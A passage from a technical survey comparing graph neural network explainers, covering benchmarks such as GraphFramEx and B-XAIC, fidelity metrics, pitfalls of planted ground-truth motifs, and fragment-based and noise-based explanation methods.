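The number of edges removed also affects whether the comparison is fair. Some explainers give positive scores to only a few edges, and others to nearly all of them. Once the evaluator has removed every edge with a positive score, the order of the rest is arbitrary. GInX-Eval therefore compares explainers after removing a fraction of edges close to the size of the ground-truth explanation, which is 3.9% of the edges in MUTAG and 23.5% in MNISTbin.

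A comparison across the three families also has to specify:

- whether the masks are soft or hard, how negative scores rank, and how node scores became edge scores
- both Fid+ and Fid-, since each favours explainers with a matching objective, and whether the differences are signed
- which altered graphs the evaluator used, how many it sampled, and whether it fine-tuned the network
- the results of random edges and of a structure-based score under the same rules

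When the research question doesn't determine which kind of removal to use, Di Mauro and colleagues advise running both. If an explainer outscores the others under both, its lead is more likely due to the explainer than to the test.

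## Why did PageRank win on synthetic graphs and lose on real ones?

Amara and colleagues built *GraphFramEx* to compare all three families on the same test, and the best method depended on the kind of graph. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, personalised PageRank came first and Saliency was among the least accurate methods. On ten real graphs, Saliency came first and PageRank ranked lower. On a graph of eBay transactions, GNNExplainer beat both.

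### The protocol

Amara and colleagues tested all ten explainers in the study's three groups, with random scores as a control. For each graph, they trained a GCN with two or three layers, explained its predictions for 100 test nodes, kept the ten highest-scoring edges of each explanation, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

GraphFramEx ranked the methods by the characterization score, which is high only if an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. The score combines Fid+ and Fid-, which here count changes in the predicted label and ignore changes in probability. An explanation whose removal takes the network from 99% sure to 51% sure therefore gets no credit. GraphFramEx tested every method in four settings, pairing a soft or hard mask with an explanation of either the predicted label or the true one.

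Of the real graphs, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks of papers. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of linked Wikipedia pages, which the network classifies by traffic. In Actor, edges link actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page, and in Facebook they link official pages. The last three graphs consist of university web pages. In most of the real graphs, the node features record which words occur in a text.

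| Graph | Nodes | Edges per node | Features | Classes | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2.0 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.80 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 1.4 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.68 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 2.2 | 500 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 15.9 | 2,325 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 41.7 | 2,089 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Actor | 7,600 | 4.4 | 931 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Facebook | 22,470 | 7.6 | 4,714 | 4 | 0.93 |
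| Cornell | 183 | 1.6 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Texas | 183 | 1.7 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.51 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 2.0 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.54 |

### Planted houses, grids and cycles

The synthetic graphs are built as in the GNNExplainer paper, by attaching 60 to 80 copies of a small motif to a base graph. The base graph is either a tree or a random network in which a few nodes have many edges. The motif is a five-node house, a five-node bottle, a six-node cycle or a nine-node grid. A node's label indicates whether it belongs to a motif and, for houses and bottles, its position in the motif. All nodes have the same features. The ground-truth explanation for a node is the motif that contains it.

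A house has a roof node, two shoulders and two floor corners, joined by six edges. Suppose that one floor corner connects to a base-graph node with ten edges, and that the roof is the target. With a restart probability of 0.15, and with node scores averaged into edge scores, PageRank gives approximately:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Roof to each shoulder | 0.23 |
| Shoulder to shoulder | 0.20 |
| Each shoulder to the floor corner below | 0.14 |
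| Floor corner to floor corner | 0.09 |
| House to base graph | 0.06 |

The six edges that PageRank ranks highest are exactly the edges of the house motif. Amara and colleagues cut each explanation to the size of the motif before computing F1, so PageRank scores 1 here without using any information about the neural network.

The house corner that joins the base graph is a harder target. PageRank's top six edges then include five house edges and the connecting edge. Distance does worse because the base-graph node's nine other edges tie with three of the house's edges. With ties broken at random, it finds fewer than three of the house's six edges on average. PageRank avoids this problem because the walker's visits to the base graph spread over many nodes, each with a low score.

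Constant features also help PageRank, because ignoring them loses no information.

PageRank had the highest F1 on the synthetic graphs. It also had the highest characterization score and the best trade-off between score and computing time, so its lead didn't come only from matching the planted explanations. The neighborhood around a target in these graphs is so small that keeping only a few nearby edges can preserve the prediction, and removing them can change it.

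Saliency's poor performance is harder to explain. The theorem linking random walks to GCNs implies that saliency scores should resemble those of a short random walk from the target, and short walks do well on planted motifs. The trained networks may have departed from the average behaviour that the theorem describes. Averaging node scores into edge scores can't be the whole reason, since PageRank's scores were converted the same way.

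### The ranking on real graphs

Across the ten real graphs and four settings, Saliency had the highest characterization score, and the gradient-based methods did better as a group than the perturbation-based ones. It was also the fastest of the strong methods. With a hard mask and the predicted label as the target, Occlusion scored higher than Saliency but took about 10,000 times as long.

Amara and colleagues found that Saliency was by far the best at picking necessary edges, meaning those whose removal changed the prediction. Only Saliency, Distance and Occlusion reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings.

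Occlusion, Grad-CAM and PageRank did better than Saliency on sufficiency, although most methods had a Fid- close to 0. Fid- was probably low partly because a GCN gives each node an edge to itself. If a paper's own words reveal its topic, the network can often classify it with hardly any citations, so almost any ten edges count as a sufficient explanation. This could explain why PageRank still did well on sufficiency.

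Its weakness was necessity, and ignoring the features can't be the only cause, because Distance ignores them too. Hubs offer another explanation. Suppose that the target has two neighbours, a hub with 30 edges and a node with no other edges. PageRank sends the walker to the hub so often that the hub scores 0.35, more than the target's own 0.25. After averaging, the edges compare as follows:

- target to hub: 0.30
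- hub to each of its 29 other neighbours: 0.181
- target to the small neighbour: 0.178

PageRank's top ten edges include the target's edge to the hub and nine edges beyond it, but not its edge to the small neighbour. If the prediction depends on that neighbour, removing the explanation leaves the edge that matters in place. Ranking edges by distance puts both of the target's edges first, so both are removed. Hubs are rarely next to the target in the planted motifs, but they often are in citation and web graphs.

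No method performed best in every setting. For explanations of the predicted label, Saliency did worse than Occlusion on Wisconsin, Actor and Facebook. Amara and colleagues used the results to build a decision tree for choosing a method based on the label to be explained, the type of mask, the network's accuracy, and whether the user wants a necessary or a sufficient explanation.

Amara and colleagues changed their summary of the reversal between versions. In June 2022, they wrote that gradient-based methods, "in particular Saliency", were best when the graph structure was more complex and the nodes had meaningful features. In the version published that December, they credited gradient-based methods in general and mentioned complex structure but not features. The earlier wording is more careful because it includes Saliency, the one method that clearly led, and meaningful node features, the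 condition that best separates the two groups of graphs.

### The eBay fraud graph

The eBay graph has 288,853 nodes and about 1.2 million edges. Of its 207,749 transactions, 3,081 (1.48%) are fraudulent. The other nodes are the accounts, tokens and addresses that transactions share. The eBay team sampled a connected graph by starting from a set of transactions and following links for three hops, with at most 32 neighbours per hop. Amara and colleagues explained only fraudulent transactions that the network had classified correctly.

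GNNExplainer was by far the best method here, and perturbation-based methods as a group beat the other two families. Most methods found sufficient explanations, but GNNExplainer's were also necessary. Amara and colleagues attribute this to its separate masks for edges and features, whereas Saliency and Integrated Gradients derive their edge scores from their node-feature scores.

Deriving edge scores from node scores is particularly damaging for Integrated Gradients on this dataset. Only transactions have features, and all other nodes have zero vectors. The baseline is also zero, so every payment token and address gets a score of exactly 0. Each edge joins a transaction to one of these nodes and gets half the transaction's score, so all of a transaction's edges tie. If a suspicious payment shares a stolen token with one fraud and a shipping address with an innocent customer, Integrated Gradients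 cannot rank the token's edge above the address's.

The result is weaker evidence about fraud than it might seem. The network's accuracy was 0.953, but labelling every transaction legitimate would give 0.985. Averaged over the two classes, its precision was 0.566 and its recall 0.70. If the test data contained the usual share of fraud, these figures imply that the network caught about 44% of the frauds and that roughly one in seven of the transactions it flagged was fraudulent. The explanations cover the frauds that this network could recognise, which may be the ones with the plainest evidence.

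### Five ways a planted answer can mislead

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021), published a year before *GraphFramEx*, described five pitfalls in evaluating explainers against planted patterns. Each one makes the planted pattern a poor test of whether an explainer has found what the network uses.

**Bias terms.** A network that separates two patterns needs to recognise only one of them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a network that outputs the class of pattern A by default, through a constant term, and switches only when it finds pattern B. No explainer can find pattern A in this network's computation. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds GNNs from decision trees so that a person can read every step, gives a real example. On graphs that contain either a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognise houses and treated cycles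 as "not houses". Its explanations were right for houses but wrong for cycles.

**Redundant evidence.** A network may need only part of the pattern. On trees with attached six-node cycles, *DT+GNN* learned to detect neighbours with exactly two edges, which are rare in a tree and normal on a cycle. The correct explanation for this network is the neighbours' neighbours, which account for those degrees. On a six-node cycle, two steps in each direction cover four of the six edges. An explainer that returns only those four is faithful to the network, but the benchmark gives it a lower score for missing the other two.

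**Trivial answers.** If the planted answer is the target's immediate surroundings, the nearest neighbours or the nodes with the highest PageRank will match it.

A network that has not learned the task cannot have based its predictions on the planted pattern, so scoring an explainer against that pattern penalizes it for the network's failure.

Some architectures force a network to use parts of the graph outside the planted pattern. For example, a GCN scales the messages of the floor corner that connects a house to the base graph by the corner's degree, which includes the connecting edge. That edge therefore affects the prediction, and a faithful explainer may report it, but the planted answer leaves it out.

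Four of these pitfalls (bias terms, redundant evidence, weak models and mismatched architectures) lower the scores of explainers that follow the GNN closely. They don't affect PageRank, which doesn't use the GNN, and the trivial answers raise its score. F1 on planted motifs can therefore rank the families almost in reverse order of how much they depend on the GNN.

Amara and colleagues similarly argue that the way people construct a label isn't necessarily how a GNN arrives at it, and they question whether "ground truth" is the right term for a planted motif. The pitfalls explain PageRank's F1, but its high characterization score on the same graphs needs the other explanation, that the relevant neighbourhoods were small and close to the target.

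### Infection, Community and Negative Evidence

Faber and colleagues also proposed three benchmarks in which the correct explanation is not simply the target's surroundings. They compared two gradient-based explainers, Saliency and Integrated Gradients, and three perturbation-based ones, Occlusion, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. The test accuracy of their networks ranged from 0.81 to 1.00.

In **Infection**, the model predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* uses four message-passing layers by default, passes the states from all of them to the final prediction, and repeats the experiment ten times. Using every layer suits the task because an infection three steps away first shows up in the third layer. Combined with summing messages instead of averaging them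 as a GCN does, this also reduces the influence of edges off the path.

Structure-based scores do badly here by construction. If every node has four neighbours and the nearest infected node is three steps from the target, the correct explanation has three edges, only one of which touches the target. Distance and PageRank rank the target's four edges first and tie among them, so their top three edges include, on average, 0.75 correct edges out of three.

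In their rerun of the benchmark, He, Rafiey and colleagues avoided two of the pitfalls by excluding some nodes from the test. They left out nodes five or more steps from any infection, which have no correct explanation because the network classifies them by the absence of a signal. They also left out nodes with more than one shortest path to an infection, where the evidence would be redundant.

In **Community**, the task is to identify the densely connected group a node belongs to. The evidence comes from many nodes, so an explainer has to separate neighbours in the same group from neighbours in other groups. This benchmark suits PageRank better than Infection does, because a random walk that starts inside a dense group tends to stay there. Distance lacks this advantage because it gives all direct neighbours the same score, whatever their group.

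On the Negative Evidence task, which has red and blue neighbours, the rerun by He, Rafiey and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's masks almost exactly matched the positive edge gradients. The raw edge gradients recovered the correct explanation, with opposite signs for the two colours, while GNNExplainer kept only the supporting neighbours. PageRank cannot separate the colours.

Amara and colleagues report that rankings on these three benchmarks are consistent with those on real graphs, unlike rankings on planted motifs. They did not run *GraphFramEx* on the three benchmarks, though they recommend them to others. This agreement suggests that PageRank won because of how the motif datasets were designed. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* addresses the same problem with ShapeGGen, which generates graphs whose ground-truth explanations are meant to withstand the known pitfalls.

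### Saliency and the wrong predictions

The result on real graphs also has problems, the first being that the networks were often inaccurate. On Actor, which has five classes, accuracy was 0.29, not far above the 0.20 expected from random guessing. On Squirrel it was 0.38. On Texas, accuracy was 0.51, but average recall over the five classes was only 0.28, compared with 0.20 for giving every page the same label. That network had learned little beyond which classes were common. Accuracy averaged 0.61 over the ten graphs.

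On five of the graphs, Amara and colleagues evaluated correct and wrong predictions separately. Scores fell for the wrong ones, and only Saliency still explained the network's behaviour well. An average over all nodes therefore favours Saliency, because the network predicted a large group of them wrongly. Amara and colleagues argue that earlier papers are biased towards gradient-based methods because they mix the two kinds of prediction without saying so.

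They attribute Saliency's success to its access to the model's internals. That access can't fully explain it, because Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM also use the internals, and GNNExplainer trains its mask with gradients through the network.

Part of the fall also comes from the score. When the explanation concerns the true label $y_i$, Amara and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big|\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{S} = y_i)\big|,$$

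where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction on the full graph and $\hat y_i^{S}$ the prediction on the explanation alone. Suppose that the network wrongly labels a biology paper as physics, and that an explainer finds the citations that point to biology. Run on those citations alone, the network now answers biology. The difference is $|0 - 1| = 1$, the worst possible value. The score punishes the explainer for finding the evidence for the true label, although this is what an explanation of the phenomenon is supposed to do.

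### Converted masks and a single architecture

The conversion from node scores to edge scores may have helped Saliency. If the target's own features matter most to the network, as they often do in text-based graphs, all of the target's edges rank at the top. Removing the top ten edges then cuts most targets off from all their neighbours. On Cora, the average node has about four neighbours. Saliency would then do much the same as Distance, which also scored well on necessity, and part of its lead would come from the conversion. *GraphFramEx* doesn't separate the effect of the conversion from that of the gradients. Edge gradients, which need no conversion, would have been a useful comparison.

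A ten-edge explanation also covers the whole immediate neighbourhood of a typical CiteSeer paper but only a small part of a typical Squirrel page's. Amara and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 100 edges, but the overall ranking uses ten.

The main results come only from GCNs, and for GCNs the ranking may depend on how the evaluator removes edges. The experiments on synthetic graphs used the GCN implementation from the GNNExplainer paper, while those on real graphs used the original GCN code.

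The synthetic and real graphs therefore differ in their features, neighbourhood sizes, network accuracy and code. Removing the features from a real graph, or adding informative ones to the planted houses, would show how much of the reversal each difference explains. Amara and colleagues ran neither test, so their claim that gradient-based methods gain from meaningful features is plausible but untested.

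## Which family finds the atoms and motifs known to determine a label?

In the benchmarks with planted houses, the nodes that an explainer should find surrounded the target node, so PageRank could find them without using the graph neural network. This shortcut doesn't work for predictions about whole molecules, which have no target node. Molecules can also be labeled by exact chemical rules, such as whether they contain boron, so the atoms that an explainer should find are known.

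### Seven rules for real molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* builds a benchmark from such rules. It takes 50,000 molecules, averaging about 35 atoms, from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and labels each one for seven tasks. The last column of the table gives the macro-F1 of a GIN, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels.

| Task | Positive if the molecule contains | Positive molecules | Atoms in the known answer | Macro-F1 of GIN |
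|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | a boron atom | 2% | 4% | 99.5% |
| P | a phosphorus atom | 13% | 4% | 99.9% |
| X | a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) | 56% | 6% | 99.9% |
| Indole | a benzene ring fused to a pyrrole ring | 37% | 31% | 98.2% |
| PAINS | one of 480 patterns that cause false positives in laboratory screens | 33% | 34% | 91.9% |
| Rings-count | more than four rings | 30% | 64% | 99.5% |
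| Rings-max | a ring of more than six atoms | 6% | 27% | 70.0% |

The GIN learned every task well except rings-max, where always predicting "no" would score 49%. A poor explanation on that task may therefore come from the network rather than the explainer.

For molecules that contain the pattern, the benchmark uses the AUROC with which the explainer ranks the pattern's atoms above the rest (the pattern score). If the pattern is absent, no atom is more relevant than another, so a good explainer should give all atoms similar scores. The null score is the share of these molecules in which no atom's score is an outlier, meaning that it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Rescaling or shifting all the scores doesn't change which ones are outliers, so the null score can be used to compare methods with different scales.

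*B-XAIC Dataset* doesn't test structure-based explainers. Two of these, Distance and personalised PageRank, can't run without a target node. PageRank without restarts can, and it scores each atom in proportion to its number of bonds. Halogens almost always have one bond, so this score would rank them last, tied with every other atom that has one bond. If a fifth of the other atoms also have one bond, its AUROC for finding halogens is 0.10. The score would do better on rings, whose atoms have at least two bonds, but it cannot distinguish a boron atom from a carbon atom with the same number of bonds.

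### Atom scores by family

The table gives the results for the GIN. The columns for single tasks cover only molecules that the network classified correctly.

| Method | Null score, all tasks | Pattern score, all tasks | Pattern score, PAINS | Pattern score, rings-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
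| Input×Gradient | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| *Average of these gradient methods* | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| *Average of these perturbation methods* | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

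Gradient-based methods were better at locating a pattern, while perturbation-based methods were better at avoiding false patterns. The exceptions were Deconvolution, which did well on both, and Shapley value sampling, which performed like a gradient-based method. Two surrogate methods, which approximate the GIN with a simpler network, had the lowest null scores, 0.12 and 0.22.

The gradient methods have low null scores because they measure derivatives, which are usually non-zero wherever information can reach the output. In a network that sums messages, an atom with many bonds sends its state along more routes than a terminal atom, so it tends to get a larger derivative. The scores therefore vary even in a molecule without the pattern. The benchmark counts this variation as an error, although it accurately reflects the network's sensitivity.

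High null scores also need some caution, because masks that keep many atoms pass the outlier rule more easily. If a hard mask gives 6 of 20 atoms a 1 and the rest a 0, the middle half of the scores runs from 0 to 1, so no atom is an outlier and the explanation passes. A mask that keeps only 3 of the 20 fails. SubgraphX returns sets of atoms, so their size may explain part of its 0.94 score.

Four of the tasks also have a known answer for bonds. On these, the gradient methods had pattern scores of 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.59 for GNNExplainer. PGExplainer scored highest, at 0.72, but its null score was 0.02, which means it singled out particular bonds in 98% of the molecules without a pattern.

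### From single atoms to rings

Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, ran six of these explainers on a GIN for all seven tasks and added their own network, SEAL. The table gives the pattern scores for atoms.

| Method | B | P | X | Indole | PAINS | Rings-count | Rings-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
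| Saliency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Deconvolution | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
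| SEAL | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

These numbers are not comparable with the previous table because the benchmark's pattern scores changed between versions. For the GIN, Deconvolution's average rose from 0.54 to 0.81 and GraphMask's from 0.50 to 0.66, while the null scores barely changed. GraphMask's rise is consistent with an evaluator reading each ranking in whichever direction fits the answer better, since even random rankings would then average above 0.5. Different settings could also explain it. The results of Musiał and colleagues are closer to the earlier version and are most useful for comparing tasks.

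Most gradient methods found single atoms almost perfectly, did fairly well on indole and PAINS, and were near or below chance on rings. GNNExplainer stayed near 0.5 even on boron, where one atom determines the label and the network predicts it almost without error. This may be because the network is so confident. GNNExplainer minimises $-\log p$, whose gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$. If the network is 99.99% sure, the mask gets almost no signal about which atom to keep, and the size penalty lowers all the scores alike.

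A more exact perturbation method wouldn't fully solve the harder tasks. For small molecules, B-XAIC computed exact Shapley values by running the GIN on every subset of atoms. The average AUROC was 1.00 for boron, phosphorus and halogens and 0.98 for indole, but 0.77 for PAINS and 0.76 for large rings. On one PAINS molecule it was 0.10. Exact Shapley values have no sampling error, so either the network relied on atoms outside the pattern or it responded erratically to molecules with missing atoms.

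The nine atoms of an indole determine the label only together, so the rule assigns no effect to any smaller group. An explainer that can represent only single atoms and pairs has to spread this joint effect over 36 pairs whose true effect is zero. GraphSHAP-IQ, which computes joint effects for GNNs, must include interactions among up to nine atoms to represent an indole exactly, and the computation it needs grows exponentially. GraphSHAP-IQ had a pattern score of 0.52 on PAINS.

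The method of removing an atom also matters. Deleting one atom of a ring opens the ring, but setting its features to zero, as SubgraphX does, leaves every bond in place, so the network never receives a molecule without the ring. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has the same limitation when it scores atoms, because its path changes only the features.

Ring counting has a further difficulty, which is that a network can count rings without locating any. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus 1. With $d_v$ as the number of bonds of atom $v$, this is

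$$\text{rings} = 1 + \sum_{v}\left(\frac{d_v}{2} - 1\right).$$

A GIN that sums over atoms could learn this formula. A branching atom with three bonds would add 0.5, a terminal atom would subtract 0.5, and a ring atom with two bonds would contribute nothing. A faithful explainer would highlight the molecule's ends and branches and get a poor pattern score. It is unknown whether the GINs in these studies learned the formula, but if they did, that would explain why their predictions are near-perfect while the explanations score close to chance.

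### Scoring whole fragments

SEAL avoids atom-by-atom scores. It first cuts the molecule into chemically meaningful fragments, such as ring systems and side chains. It then adds up the final atom states $h_v$ within each fragment $\mathcal{F}_i$, normalises the sum, and turns it into one contribution $c_i$ with a small network. The prediction is the sum of the contributions and a constant:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i} c_i.$$

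SEAL's explanation is the contribution of each fragment to the prediction, so it needs no separate explainer. Messages could still carry information from one fragment to another, so SEAL uses separate weights for messages within and between fragments and shrinks the between-fragment weights with a penalty $\lambda$. A strong penalty worked best for the phosphorus label, which depends on a single atom. For PAINS the best value was 0, because information has to travel across the molecule.

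On ring counting, SEAL scored 0.98 and the next best method scored 0.69. The atoms of a ring matter together, and a fragment score gives them all the same value, whereas the atom-level methods tended to concentrate their scores on a few.

The same sharing lowers the score when the pattern is smaller than the fragment. Boron often occurs in complex structures that SEAL's procedure doesn't cut apart. If boron belongs to a six-atom fragment, all six atoms tie for first place. Such ties help to explain the score of 0.88.

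SEAL's 0.34 on rings-max is harder to explain, since the network predicted that label almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). Musiał and colleagues point to the rarity of large rings and the complex structures around them. Shared scores alone would only cause ties, but a value below 0.5 means that fragments without the large ring tended to outrank the one that contained it.

SEAL is also a different network from the GIN. Its results show that fragment scores can recover a ring count, but they don't help a user who has to explain an existing GNN.

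### Noise instead of masking

For perturbation-based methods, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to the mask. Multiplying a message by 0.5 reduces its squared length to a quarter, and this shrinkage builds up from layer to layer, an effect they call scale drift. Like other distribution shifts, scale drift can change the output even if the masked edge carried no useful information.

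Their alternative mixes the message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon.$$

At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. The random direction averages to zero, so the expected squared length is $\rho\|m\|^2 + (1-\rho)\|m\|^2 = \|m\|^2$ for every $\rho$. Multiplying the message by an ordinary mask value of $\rho$ would reduce its squared length to $\rho^2\|m\|^2$.

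NICE uses this noise in two steps:

1. It learns a value of $\rho$ for each edge. The objective lowers these values as far as possible while the predicted probability, over 16 noise samples, stays close to the original and varies little.
2. It starts from pure noise on every edge, raises all the values along a straight line to the learned ones, and adds up the gradients on the way. Each edge's score is its share of the recovered prediction.

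NICE therefore combines a perturbation method's objective with the path of Integrated Gradients. The table gives the AUROC for bonds on the B-XAIC tasks, again with a GIN.

| Task | Saliency | Guided Backpropagation | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indole | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| PAINS | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Rings-count | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
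| Rings-max | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

NICE performed best on every task. The gradient methods did better than GNNExplainer on PAINS and slightly better on large rings, but unlike GNNExplainer they fell below chance on ring counting. Luo, Yin and colleagues also measured what share of the correct bonds each method ranked in its top 30% of bonds. In the ring-counting task, about 62% of bonds are in rings, so no method could recover more than about half of them. NICE recovered 44%, random scores 30% and Saliency 28%.

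NICE's lead over other explainers depends partly on how well those explainers were run. On PAINS, PGExplainer's bond score was 0.64 in the NICE experiments, but *B-XAIC Dataset* reports 0.77 for it, about the same as NICE's 0.76.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the noise. Luo, Yin and colleagues perturbed molecules according to the correct explanation and according to random scores, and measured how much the prediction degraded.

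| Task | Perturbation | Correct explanation | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-count | masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-count | noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-max | masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-max | noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Noise kept the network's output much closer to normal than masking did, as intended, but it did so almost regardless of which edges were spared. On large rings, masking separated the correct explanation from the random one, but noise did not. A stable perturbation is of little use for ranking edges if the prediction stays the same whichever edges are spared. NICE's advantage may therefore come as much from its training objective and integration step as from the noise.

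### Adding up features and counting houses

Ring counting is hard to interpret because the network may use a formula that ignores individual rings. Planted shapes allow a similar test with a simpler structure. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, trained GINs to predict a number for a whole graph containing planted houses. The correct explanation is the set of nodes in the houses.

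| Task | Number to predict | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Reg 1 | sum of the node features inside the planted house | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| BA-Reg 2 | number of planted houses | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In BA-Reg 1, each house node adds its own feature value to the answer, which suits a method that divides the output among the features, whereas in BA-Reg 2 only the shape matters. Results from AMIGA, an interpretable model by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, confirm the difference. The model adds up separate contributions from features, small structural patterns, and combinations of the two. On BA-Reg 2, its average error was 5.15 houses with features alone and 0.01 with patterns added. Its own explanations scored 0.99 on BA-Reg 1 and 1.00 on BA-Reg 2.

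Poor training can't be the reason for the 0.22, because the GIN's average error on BA-Reg 2 was only 0.17 houses. On BA-Reg 1, where the explanations were better, its error was 108, compared with 4 for AMIGA.

An AUROC of 0.22 means that a node outside the houses outranks a node inside them in 78% of comparisons. The ranking therefore contains information about the houses, but it tends to place their nodes too low. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues don't give a cause, but it may be their scoring procedure, which adds up each node's signed Integrated Gradients scores and then takes the absolute value.

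Suppose a graph contains one house, whose five nodes contribute 0.2 each. Outside it, a hub contributes 3 and its three neighbours contribute −1 each, so these four cancel out and the network correctly predicts one house. Ranking nodes by absolute value puts all four outside nodes above all five house nodes, which gives an AUROC of 0. Ranking them by signed score puts only the hub above the house nodes, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

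GNNExplainer learned one score per node and had a further advantage because the task was to count houses. In a yes-or-no task, it can keep one piece of evidence and drop the rest. A network that predicts eight houses will usually not predict eight from a graph with only one, so here GNNExplainer usually had to keep more of them. Its evaluation score still varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

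### Conditions that favour each family

Gradient-based methods have an advantage when a single local pattern determines the label. If that pattern is one atom, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients can attribute nearly the whole output to it, because the network's evidence lies in that atom's features. If it has several atoms, as an indole does, Saliency and Guided Backpropagation do slightly better than those two.

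Methods that divide credit have an advantage when a graph contains several patterns that are each enough to determine the label. In B-XAIC's halogen task, any one halogen atom makes the label positive, and molecules with halogens contain 1.8 halogen atoms on average. If a molecule has two chlorine atoms, occlusion can score both at 0, because removing either one leaves the other as sufficient evidence. GNNExplainer may keep only one, and the benchmark then counts the other as missed. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can rank both at the top.

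Perturbation-based methods usually did better than gradient-based methods at identifying the bonds in rings and the nodes in house motifs, but not the atoms in rings, where Guided Backpropagation did best. SEAL and AMIGA, which build the relevant fragments or shapes into the network, gave the most accurate explanations.

When the pattern is absent, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX are the safest choices, while most gradient methods still highlight something. A mask cannot mark a missing boron atom, so the most an explainer can do is avoid singling out an atom that is present.

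## Do edge masks and feature masks favour different families?

An explainer that finds the right edges may not find the right node features, and most comparisons test only one of the two. Nerini and colleagues score each explanation's edge mask and feature mask separately. In their benchmark, GNNExplainer ranked features almost as well as the best gradient methods but ranked edges barely better than chance, while Deconvolution ranked edges well and features poorly.

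### Eight explainers on ten tasks

The benchmark has five graphs, each with a node task and a link task. Three graphs have classification tasks: the Cora citation network, a GitHub network of developers who follow each other, and BA-Shapes, which contains planted house-shaped subgraphs. The other two have regression tasks. One is a MovieLens graph of films, where the model predicts a film's average rating or the share of viewers that two films have in common. The other is a synthetic graph whose labels are weighted sums over the features of a node and its two-hop neighbourhood.

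Nerini and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT for each task and ran every explainer on the same 100 nodes or links. Six of the eight explainers pass a signal backward through the network: Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The other two, GNNExplainer and GraphMask, learn masks. The study included no structure-based explainers. This setup gives only 16,000 cases, so most of the study's roughly two million explanations must come from repeated runs, which test whether an explainer produces the same result each time.

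### Effective Compactness and Pertinence

Effective Compactness counts how many changes, made in the explainer's order, it takes to alter the prediction. For an edge mask, the evaluator deletes edges one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and reruns the network after each deletion until the predicted class changes or, in regression, the output passes a threshold. A lower count is better. The count stops at 100 because Nerini and colleagues think a person could not inspect a longer list.

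Pertinence uses the same sequence of deletions and measures the share of steps at which the explainer's order has brought the output strictly lower than a random order has, averaged over 30 to 100 random orders. A random ranking should score 0.5.

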